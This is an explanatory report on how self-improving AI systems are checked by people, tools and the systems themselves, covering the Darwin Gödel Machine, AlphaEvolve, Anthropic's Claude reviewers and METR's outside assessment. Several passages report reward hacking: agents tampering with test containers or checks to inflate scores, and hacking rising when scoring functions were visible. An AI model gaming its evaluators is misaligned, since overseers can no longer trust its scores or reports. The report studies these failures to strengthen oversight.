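# Who checks a self-improving AI system: people, tools and the system itself

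## What is a self-improving AI system, and what does checking one involve?

A self-improving AI system is one whose output changes its own weights, code, tools or training process, or those of its successor, the version that replaces it once a change goes in. Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) traces the idea from Good through Eliezer Yudkowsky's "seed AI" of 2007 to essays that AI companies published in 2026. For most of that time no such machine existed, but modest versions do now. Language models train on text they generated themselves, and coding agents edit their own source code.

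Someone or something has to judge whether a self-improving AI system's new version is better than the old one, and the process can be no better than that judgement. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) define a system as self-improving when it takes part in producing a better version of itself or its outputs, where some evaluator defines "better". They trace every self-evaluation failure they catalogue to this dependence on an evaluator.

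### The loop in six stages

A self-improving system goes round the same cycle many times, and people, programs and the system itself can each do part of the work.

1. Choose a goal: decide what the next version should do better.
2. Propose a change that might achieve it.
3. Carry the change out, by writing the code or running the training.
4. Score the result, with tests or with someone's judgement.
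5. Accept or reject it. This is the acceptance gate, the point at which a change stays or goes.
6. Deploy the successor and watch what happens.

Once a new version is accepted, it starts proposing changes itself. Accepting a bad version is therefore worse than an ordinary software bug, because the bad version may go on to write later ones.

### One change, followed through the loop

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that fixes software bugs and also edits its own code. It could change only its scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools that turn a language model into an agent. The model itself, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed fixed. The edit that produced the agent they number 24 is a good example of such a change.

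People chose the goal, which was to solve more problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects. A solution counts if the project's own tests pass. A fixed program picked a parent version of the agent, which went through the logs of its own attempts and proposed a feature to build next, a better editing tool. The old tool could only overwrite a whole file, while the new one replaces one exact passage with another and returns an error if the passage is missing or occurs twice. The agent wrote the code and five small tests for the new tool.

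The score came from SWE-bench tasks, not from those five tests. Each new version attempted 10 tasks and then, if it could still edit code, another 50. A version that solved over 40% of the 60 and ranked among the best two so far went on to 200 tasks. Testing in stages saved money, and the larger sets gave a steadier estimate, since the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

A version entered the archive if it compiled and could still edit a codebase, whatever its score. The score then affected how often the program chose it as a parent. This rule admitted two versions in the best agent's lineage that scored lower than their parents. Agent 24 became the ancestor of many later versions.

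After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. Zhang and colleagues did not put it to work on real software. They ran everything in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), monitored the code changes and recorded each version's ancestry. They came closest to the sixth stage when they tested the agent on Polyglot, a second coding benchmark that they hadn't used to choose it. It solved 28.9% of the tasks there, compared with 14.2% for the original. The agent had therefore gained some general coding skill, but a coding test could provide little evidence about its behaviour outside coding.

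### What the system may change

The scaffold is the easiest part for a system to change, because it is ordinary code. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes an agent that can edit its entire codebase, including its prompts, and whose score rose from 17% to 53% on a sample of SWE-bench tasks. Other systems change their own weights by training on data or rewards they produced. A system can also rewrite training code. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes a standing test in which Claude models must speed up the code that trains a small AI model while still passing the same correctness checks.

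A system can also change its improver, the part that decides which changes to make. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a hand-written routine governed how the agent turned its logs into instructions. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that routine editable too, but kept the evaluation fixed. They say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* (2003) goes further with a theoretical design in which even the program that searches for proofs that a change is worthwhile can rewrite itself, if it finds such a proof.

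Tests give some indication of whether a change made the system better or worse, unless the change is to the tests themselves. In that case, the score can rise while the system stays the same, and a loop that looks only at the score can't distinguish this from a real improvement. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an exploit that scored 100% on three coding benchmarks without solving any tasks. The official checker accepted the output of tests run in a container (a packaged software environment) that the agent or its patch could modify.

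Even read access to its scoring functions can make an agent more likely to engage in reward hacking (raising the measured score without doing the intended task). In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues asked the agent to fix a fault in which the language model writes out a tool call and its result without running the tool. They hid the scoring functions from the agent because they had found that reward hacking happened more often when the functions were visible.

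An AI system can help fix flaws in tests. Veritas is a program that writes checkers for other agents' work, and its developers improved it in a loop of 32 rounds. An edit survived only if the resulting checkers agreed better with a benchmark's official verdicts on a separate set of tasks, and four edits met that condition. This worked because the program could rewrite the checkers but not the official verdicts used to judge them.

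A stricter version of this is the outside check, which the system being improved cannot write, see or directly optimise for. It is usually a held-out test, a set of items that developers keep from the system and use only to judge it. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) split a coding benchmark this way for an agent that rewrites its own scaffold. They used 48 problems to steer the search and another 100 to score the version it returned.

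### What a verdict means

A verifier is the person, program or model that decides whether a piece of work is correct. It checks the work against a specification, which states what counts as correct. Chen and colleagues reserve the word "verifier" for checkers that come with a guarantee and call the rest "judges", but this report uses the broader sense because it makes people and programs easier to compare.

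A verifier can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Let x be a task and z a proposed answer. R(x, z) means that z meets the specification for x, and V(x, z) means that the verifier accepts z.

- Soundness: if V(x, z), then R(x, z). A breach is a false acceptance, a verdict that lets bad work through.
- Completeness: if R(x, z), then V(x, z). A breach is a false rejection, a verdict that throws good work away.

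*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) defines soundness in essentially this way, always relative to a declared task. Neither property is much use alone. For example, a verifier that rejects everything is perfectly sound but useless.

Real verifiers both reject valid solutions and accept wrong ones. According to the Veritas paper by Zhang and colleagues, 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The screening produced SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up set of 500 tasks, but a year later 26 of them still had tests that accepted wrong fixes. Even this small share matters, because a self-improving system makes many attempts and favours the ones that pass, so it tends to accumulate the errors its verifier misses. Rejecting a valid solution usually does less harm, since the system may come up with the same idea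 again.

All of this is what software engineers call verification, which means checking whether the work meets the specification. Validation is the separate task of checking whether the specification is what anyone wanted. Suppose an agent handles refunds for an airline. The task text tells it to issue a refund, but company policy also requires it to ask the customer for confirmation first and report back afterwards. A verifier that follows only the task text will correctly pass an agent that skips both steps, even though the customer is badly served.

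The gap can also make progress look larger than it is. One task in the *Hyperagents* experiments was to predict whether a conference accepted a research paper. The score rose from 0.0 to 0.710, but the starting agent got zero because it answered in the wrong format. Zhang and colleagues note that part of the early gain came from learning the format. They add that the task measures agreement with human decisions, not the ability to write a good review.

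### People, tools and the system itself

A verifier can be a person, a tool such as a test suite or proof checker, or the system itself. A second copy of the same model counts as the system itself, even if it has a new prompt and is called a reviewer, because it has the same weights. The three kinds of verifier differ in four properties.

| | People | Tools | The system itself |
|---|---|---|---|
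| Cost per check | High: skilled time, from minutes to weeks | Usually low, once someone has built the tool | Low: the price of running the model |
| Independence from the thing checked | High, unless they rely on the system's own account of its work | High, as long as the system cannot edit them | Low: the checker may share the author's errors |
| Range of questions | Widest, including whether the goal is right | Narrow: only what someone has stated precisely | Wide, with uneven reliability |
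| Power to stop a change | Full authority on paper, but limited time to use it | Complete if the gate obeys the result, otherwise none | Whatever people or the gate grant it |

No column is best on every row, so working systems combine them. The last row gets the least attention and probably deserves more. A reviewer who finds a serious fault but cannot block the release can only advise. A person who can block it may still approve changes without reading them properly when too many arrive. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck there, and that an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. This makes review faster but somewhat less independent, since Claude also wrote most of the code.

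### Why checking is often easier than producing

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to give 8,051 takes 23 attempts if you divide by each prime in turn, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. The difference grows quickly with the size of the number. No publicly known method can find the factors of a well-chosen 600-digit number on an ordinary computer in any useful time, while a laptop can multiply those factors almost instantly.

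A lot of programming has something of this shape. Lu built a small repair agent that searches for a program matching a complete table of 256 required outputs. In the larger of his test cases, blind search needed 1,094 calls to the checker on average before it hit a correct program, and each call only had to run one candidate through the table. When the checker returned a failing input with each rejection, the average fell to about 10 calls. Both methods could solve exactly the same 2,187 tasks, so the feedback made solutions quicker to find without bringing new ones into reach. (The saving in total computation was smaller, since the agent had to filter candidates itself.)

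This asymmetry is the main reason to think a system might improve itself. The system can produce many candidates, most of them poor, and use a check that takes little effort to pick out the good ones. When the model does the checking itself, the benefit depends on what researchers call the generation-verification gap.

A research direction takes far more work to check than to propose. Anyone can propose one in a minute, but finding out whether it was a good idea may take a team a year. Even then, nobody learns what the team would have produced if it had spent that year on something else.

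Chen and colleagues separate judging a research direction that has already been proposed from deciding which questions to consider in the first place. The first is at least testable. They cite SoundnessBench, a set of 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from submissions to a machine-learning conference, with the reviewers' ratings attached. Twelve leading models showed a pervasive optimism bias on it. The second is harder, because verifiers only check answers to a question that has already been chosen. A system could therefore pass all its tests, and the tests could be valid, while it became steadily better at something no longer worth doing.

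### Partial automation and full recursive self-improvement

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean two different things. In a newsletter that Cunningham quotes, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark distinguishes a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system can design its own successor autonomously, from a "prosaic" version, in which AI tools produce a compounding speed-up in the laboratories' productivity. Full recursive self-improvement is the maximalist version. Partial automation means that AI does some of the six stages while people do or control the rest.

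Publicly known systems only partly automate AI research and development. Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, but it also says of full recursive self-improvement that "we are not there yet", and that people are still better at choosing which problems matter and which results to trust. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, similarly finds that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. This finding covers only disclosed systems, and the paper also finds that the leading laboratories do not report systematically on how much of their work they have automated.

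CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some observers see this as the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others see more mundane tools used in work that people still direct. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) distinguishes the two by whether the research process is applied to itself. An agent that makes model training cheaper has improved a product of research, but the research process that made the agent useful is no more efficient than before.

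The share of code that a machine writes is therefore a poor guide to how close anyone is to full self-improvement. A company could reach 100% while people still chose every goal and made every approval decision. A tiny program that did nothing useful would still run the whole loop without people if it picked its own goals, rewrote its own tests and installed its own successors.

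## Who checks each stage today?

People still choose the goals and decide what to release, at least in the projects described in enough detail to tell. Programs do much of the scoring in between. At one leading company, AI models now write most of the code and have started to review it. How closely people look at a change depends mainly on whether a program can score it. If one can, the improvement loop may run for weeks without anyone approving each change. Otherwise, a person or another model has to judge the change.

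### Loops in which a program decides

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better algorithms by rewriting code and keeping what scores well. To start it, a user supplies a working program, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes an evaluator, which is a function that runs any candidate program and returns one or more numbers. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that goes roughly like this:

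1. A program picks some earlier candidates from a database and puts them in a prompt together with their scores.
2. Gemini, Google's family of language models, proposes edits to the marked code.
3. The evaluator runs the edited program. It can try easy cases first and drop a candidate that fails them, which saves the cost of running the hard ones.
4. Promising candidates go into the database, and later rounds build on them.

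An automated evaluator can check code without anyone reading it, provided the evaluator measures the right thing. For some problems it clearly does. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. A program can confirm exactly that the new method gives the correct product for every pair of such matrices, and this check doesn't depend on how the search found the method.

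AlphaEvolve is also a self-improving system, in a modest way. It found a better rule for splitting up large matrix multiplications in the code that trains Gemini, which made that part of the code 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Gemini models proposed the edits, so Gemini helped speed up its own training. Novikov and colleagues call such gains moderate and say the feedback from one version of AlphaEvolve to the next takes months.

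People became involved again when a result was about to go into use. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres and tested it in a simulator built on past workloads. Google then rolled the rule out and measured it on the real machines, where it recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average. When AlphaEvolve proposed removing some unnecessary bits from a chip's circuit design, the chip's designers checked that the circuit still worked correctly.

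The evaluator is the weak point of this arrangement. If it timed the code but didn't check its answers, the loop would accumulate fast programs that give wrong answers. Novikov and colleagues name the need for an automatic evaluator as the system's main limitation. That requirement rules out most questions about whether a change is wise or safe.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is less strict about which versions it keeps, since any working version can join the archive whatever its score. Most of the selection happens later, when a program picks which version to modify next. The program favors versions with high scores and those with few descendants, but every version has at least a small chance. Zhang and colleagues fixed that rule beforehand, along with the benchmark and the language model, so the agent had no control over how the program scored its work.

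In both systems, people do their checking before the loop starts and after it ends, and have no part in deciding whether to keep or discard each version. This is reasonable when a wrong decision wastes a little computing time and the result stays in a sandbox. It's harder to defend when each accepted change goes straight into software that people rely on, as it does at an AI company.

### How Anthropic divides the work

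Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it runs a small loop of the same kind to test how much Claude can speed up some training code. The score depends only on how fast the code runs and whether it passes a fixed set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code has, so it isn't an estimate of how much faster real training becomes.

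Most of the company's work has no such clock. An engineer gives Claude a goal, Claude writes code, and someone has to decide whether to merge it into the codebase. Claude's share of the lines that reached production was over 80% in May 2026. The company's leaders have given figures of 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

Anthropic tested its automated Claude reviewer, which reads code changes before they merge, on old changes. It would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. That is a real contribution, since engineers missed all of those bugs at the time. But Anthropic gives no rate of false alarms, and a reviewer that flags everything would catch every bug. The test also used code written by people, whom Anthropic describes as some of the best engineers in the world, while the reviewer's main job from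 now on is to check code written by Claude. It may be worse at this, since it may share the blind spots of the Claude that wrote the code. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the reviewer can block a merge or only comment on it.

Claude also judges whether Claude's work succeeded. Anthropic uses a Claude judge to measure the success of coding sessions, and it counts a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The company also says its staff correct or take over from Claude less and less often. These two trends support each other less than it may seem, because both depend on the user noticing when something is wrong. If an engineer misses a subtle error, they won't correct it, and the judge may well record a success.

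Anthropic used a Claude judge more carefully in its test of research judgement. The company collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then compared each model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% the following April.

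A judge that simply preferred Claude's writing could produce numbers like these, so Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments in which the researcher's next move had been a good one. The models won only about 20% of the time, so the judge wasn't just favouring Claude's writing. The lower win rate also helps put the first result in context. Mythos Preview beat researchers at moments chosen because the researchers had gone wrong, which doesn't show that it has better judgement overall.

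Anthropic explains the bottleneck in human review with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about what happens when only part of a process gets faster. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose that reviewing takes a quarter of the time needed for a change, and everything else becomes 8 times as fast. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of only 2.9. Even if writing code took no time at all, the factor could never exceed 4. Anthropic's engineers merged about 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. With so much more code to read, there is obvious pressure to review less carefully or to let Claude do more of the reviewing.

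### Agents that run a research project

In April 2026 Anthropic published a project on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This is a standard problem in AI safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Claude agents did nearly everything in the project. They proposed hypotheses, designed and ran the experiments, and shared their findings with other agents working in parallel.

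The score for this project compares three results. The floor is how well the weak supervisor does on its own, the ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers, and in between is how well the strong model does when the weak one supervises it. The score is the share of the distance from floor to ceiling that a method recovers:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

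For example, if the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that reached 70% would have recovered half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. In the example above, those results would be scores of 64.6% and 79.4%.

The comparison isn't quite even, since two people working full time for a week put in about 80 hours, a tenth of what the agents had. It still shows that the agents could do this kind of research well when they had a score to improve. People chose the problem and created the scoring rubric, and Anthropic says setting the direction was the only meaningful role a person played.

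The result didn't transfer cleanly to the production-scale models the company sells. That is a risk with this kind of loop. The agents had many attempts at a fixed score, and some of what they found probably worked only in the setting where they found it. The score also requires correct answers, because the ceiling can't be measured without them. Those answers would be missing when a system does work that nobody can mark, which is the situation that makes the research important.

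### How much does the system lead?

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index meant to measure how far it had automated its own research and development. It reported that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February, though "leading" still meant working under human supervision. The company noted that its own models made the ratings.

This matters because people already extrapolate from the figure. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and automation is plausibly near complete by the end of that year. Others hold the figure against Anthropic. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi discusses a list of complaints about the company that includes the figure and its deals for $500 billion of computing. If the rating model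 were slightly too generous to Claude, both the forecast and the complaint would rely on an inflated figure. It would be sensible to have people outside the company rate a random sample of the same work.

People play a larger part in OpenAI's account. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. According to a Help Net Security report from the same month, a person had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, which a success rate alone would not show. OpenAI aims to have a fully fledged automated researcher by March 2028.

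### The six stages side by side

The table puts these cases together.

| Stage | People | Tools | The system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a goal | Users set AlphaEvolve's problems. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI set research priorities. | No documented role | The Darwin Gödel Machine picks the next feature to build, but towards a goal that people chose. |
| 2. Propose a change | Researchers steer Claude's sessions. | Programs pick which earlier version to build on in AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. | Gemini proposes AlphaEvolve's edits. Claude agents designed every experiment in the weak-supervision project. |
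| 3. Carry it out | Engineers correct Claude or take over. At OpenAI, people stepped in on over half of the successful longer tasks. | Sandboxes run the Darwin Gödel Machine's code. | Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. |
| 4. Score the result | People wrote AlphaEvolve's evaluators and the rubric for the weak-supervision project. | Evaluators, test suites and clocks produce the scores. | A Claude judge decides whether coding sessions succeeded. Claude models rate how much Claude led. |
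| 5. Accept or reject | Engineers review code at Anthropic, and can't keep up. | A fixed program decides in AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. | A Claude reviewer reads each change before it merges. |
| 6. Deploy and watch | Chip designers checked AlphaEvolve's circuit change. | Google measured the new scheduling rule on its own machines. | Claude traced a fault that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and confirmed the fix. |

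The system now does some work at every stage, though its part in choosing goals is small. In the last column, the entries for scoring and accepting deserve the most attention. People supervise Claude when they check the code it writes, but if Claude also reviews the code and judges whether the session went well, they may learn about a mistake only if it causes an incident.

### Checks from outside the developer

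Almost everyone in the people column works for the developer. They have good reason to want the product to work well, but also to want it finished quickly, and the public sees only what their employer publishes. Outsiders sometimes notice a problem first. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed the July 2026 attack on its systems before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

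The most thorough outside check of a self-improving loop so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests leading AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and tried to find out whether the company's progress had sped up and how much of the speed-up came from AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews. The staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing and headcount, internal surveys, and documents about autonomous research. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it thought too sensitive.

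METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

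Bot Mutiny reports that the 1.9 estimate moved between 1.1 and 2.9 when METR made different but defensible choices in the analysis. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Either Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggested, which would make the recent climb look too steep, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds another of METR's caveats, that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow and so made a poor baseline. Some acceleration seems likely, but its size is much less certain than the 1.9 figure implies.

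Access to the company affected METR's estimate. Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model had given an acceleration of 1.7. METR got a higher figure because it could include newer, unreleased models, which anyone working from public models would have missed.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. On the simplest reading, if the pace of progress has doubled from 1 to 2, AI supplies 0.8 of the increase and everything else supplies 0.2. METR stresses that this estimate is very uncertain and that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

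Employees give far higher numbers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that users of the most capable internal model estimate that they are around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR regarded these informal Slack polls as very weak evidence, since people had answered with little effort and individual speed isn't the same as company speed. But a 12-fold gain for individuals doesn't strictly contradict a twofold gain for the company. By Amdahl's law, the company would double its speed if about 55% of its work became 12 times as fast and the rest didn't change.

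Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and less through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw some signs that this would soon change. This fits the 26% figure if "led" means led with a person supervising, but it is evidence against reading the index to mean that a quarter of the research runs by itself.

### What Anthropic removed

The public can't check most of this. The terms of the assessment let Anthropic redact any information that wasn't already public, and let METR say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages and says Anthropic then removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk.

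According to thezvi, the missing parts include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. This is a serious omission because bottlenecks affect whether progress will accelerate further. METR says it saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but adds that it isn't confident in this conclusion and that its understanding changed several times as more detailed information came in. Readers need the evidence to decide how much weight to give the finding and METR's doubts about it. Infobae reports that METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

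Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that they make METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is concerned about. He said many of METR's conclusions match his own, and promised a report within weeks with Anthropic's analysis of its pace and of where it stands against its safety policy.

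McCandlish's argument against publication is fair. A recipe for faster AI development could do harm in the wrong hands, and it would be odd for a safety assessment to print one. But METR need not be the only outsider to see the evidence. A second evaluator or a government body could read the full report in confidence and say whether it agrees. Thezvi goes further and wants the US Congress to subpoena the report.

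### Checking the company's own risk report

On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined what Anthropic had told the public in August. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR used numbers from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of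 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence contained nothing false, so it took someone who had read both versions of the report to object to it. This may be the clearest example so far of what an outside check can add to a company's own account.

METR had been harsher about the company's previous report, published in February. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It objected in particular to the small sample and the framing of the questions in a survey of staff who use the models, and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The two reviews show that an evaluator can publicly criticise the company it reviews. They also show the limits of reviewing after the fact. When the November review appeared, 16 weeks after the date of the models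 it discussed, Anthropic had already trained newer ones.

### Evaluators inside the company

Companies decide what an outside evaluator may see, which may limit its independence. METR takes no payment for this work and is funded by donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Companies do give it access to their models, along with free tokens, the units in which they meter model use. Bot Mutiny says that METR used Anthropic's tokens mostly to analyse data. If so, Claude probably helped assess how much Claude had sped up Anthropic. This needn't have biased the result, but it suggests that an outside evaluator may depend on the system it is checking.

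A bigger worry is that a company can cut off an evaluator's access, which gives the evaluator a reason to stay on good terms with the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports concerns among researchers that the leading laboratories have too much influence over outside reviews, because they control both the information and the right to publish.

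Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it is letting evaluators work inside the company. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. McCandlish says this is separate from the 11-week assessment, which the company had arranged earlier. OpenAI has promised something similar.

The terms for publication are better than they were for the assessment. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three tiers of outside evaluator:

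- At the bottom, organisations such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.
- Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission.
- METR, alone at the top for now, has access close to that of an employee. Anthropic has given up its right to block METR's publications and may only ask it to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

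METR may also say what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. If Anthropic applies these categories strictly, it could no longer cut a passage merely because the passage might help a competitor. How much it can still cut depends largely on how broadly it reads "architecture".

Security professionals disagreed about how much six people can do. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the arrangement and hoped it would become standard. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs called it a pilot. Anthropic had compared the evaluators to the inspectors regulators station in large banks, but Krell pointed out that banks get whole teams of inspectors, with rotating staff and decades of practice. He argued that six people with an employee's access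 also receive the same huge volume of documents as an employee, and will spend most of their time keeping up.

Krell has a point, and Anthropic's engineers have the same problem with Claude's code. Bank inspectors have another advantage over METR because they are backed by a regulator that can order a bank to stop. The terms that CNA and UA.News report cover what METR may see and publish. They don't mention any power to halt a training run or hold back a release, so those decisions stay with Anthropic.

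## What can tests, benchmarks and proof checkers settle?

A failing test can block a change within seconds, unlike an evaluation by METR. How much protection this gives depends on what the tool establishes. Passing tests shows that code gives the right results on the cases tried. A metric shows that one version scores better than another on a particular measure. A proof checker shows that a precisely worded statement follows from axioms, the basic assumptions mathematicians start from.

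### Running code against tests

A test consists of an input and the output that the code should produce. A program runs the code on the input, usually inside a container, and compares the two outputs. Suppose an agent writes a function that counts every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. Tests for 2023, 2024 and 2025 all pass, but the function is wrong about 2100. Most century years aren't leap years, and the tests didn't include one.

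Testing every possible input would remove the doubt, and Lu's repair agent could do this because its task had only 256 cases. But a function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, which would take nearly 600 years to test at a billion per second. Passing a set of tests therefore means little unless they include cases that would expose the likely mistakes.

Benchmark checks often miss some errors. The Veritas team, Zhang and colleagues, examined τ²-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a bank. They took the reference solution to each task, left out one step or changed one value slightly, and ran the official checks on the result. On 33 of 146 tasks, the checks accepted at least one altered solution, and on those tasks they caught only 53% of the altered solutions on average. On another 23 tasks, an agent that did nothing got full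 marks, because the correct outcome left the database unchanged and nothing else counted towards the score.

Test results also depend on the environment in which the tests run. When Zhang and colleagues ran Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the benchmark's own reference solutions failed their tests on 22 of 66 tasks and got no verdict on another 10. The team attributed these results to its setup and excluded those tasks. A self-improving system would not have known the cause and would have discarded good work. An environment that the agent can alter is more dangerous, since several agents, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, have raised their scores by interfering with the check.

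### Measuring a number

A metric lets a self-improvement loop rank candidates as well as pass or fail them. Someone has to trust both the measurement and the choice of what to measure. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of specialist computer work, has a task that requires the agent to process customer transactions. The task's evaluator compares five totals but doesn't check which customer each transaction belongs to, so a program that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer" gets full marks. In a genetics task from the same benchmark, the evaluator ignores false positives, so an agent loses no marks for flagging genes that have no effect.

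Measurements also vary from run to run. Zhang and colleagues ran one coding agent twice on τ²-bench with identical settings, and its scores differed by 0.083 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A gain of 0.05 after an edit may therefore be due to chance.

The history of Veritas suggests how much the acceptance rule matters. In the first 11 rounds of its improvement loop, the developers kept an edit if the average score rose, no benchmark got worse and some regression checks passed. They accepted two edits under this rule. In the last 7 rounds, an edit also had to pass a statistical significance test and improve the score again in a second run, and no edit met all the conditions. The later edits may have been weaker, but a loose rule will sometimes accept an edit whose score rose only by chance.

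### Checking a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI models write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The process has four steps:

1. Someone translates the claim into a formal statement, with a definition for every term in it.
2. A person or a model writes a proof in the same language.
3. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.
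4. If every step passes, the statement follows from the axioms.

A test of the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1 could try a million values of x and still leave infinitely many untried. A proof can cover every value by factoring the expression as (x − 1)²(x + 1), because both factors are zero or more for every x in the range.

Anyone who relies on the result must trust Lean's kernel, which is reasonable because it is small and every Lean user depends on it. They must also check that the proof adds no axioms of its own and doesn't contain "sorry", a keyword that makes Lean accept a step without proof.

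The translation from informal claim to formal statement is harder to trust, because the kernel checks only the proof of the formal statement. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, since none are negative. A formal statement written without accounting for this may mean something different from the original sentence. Proofs about software have the same weakness. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and Lean would correctly accept a proof that it does. This problem arises even in short, ordinary programs, and proofs about a system that rewrites itself bring further difficulties.

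### When most candidates are wrong

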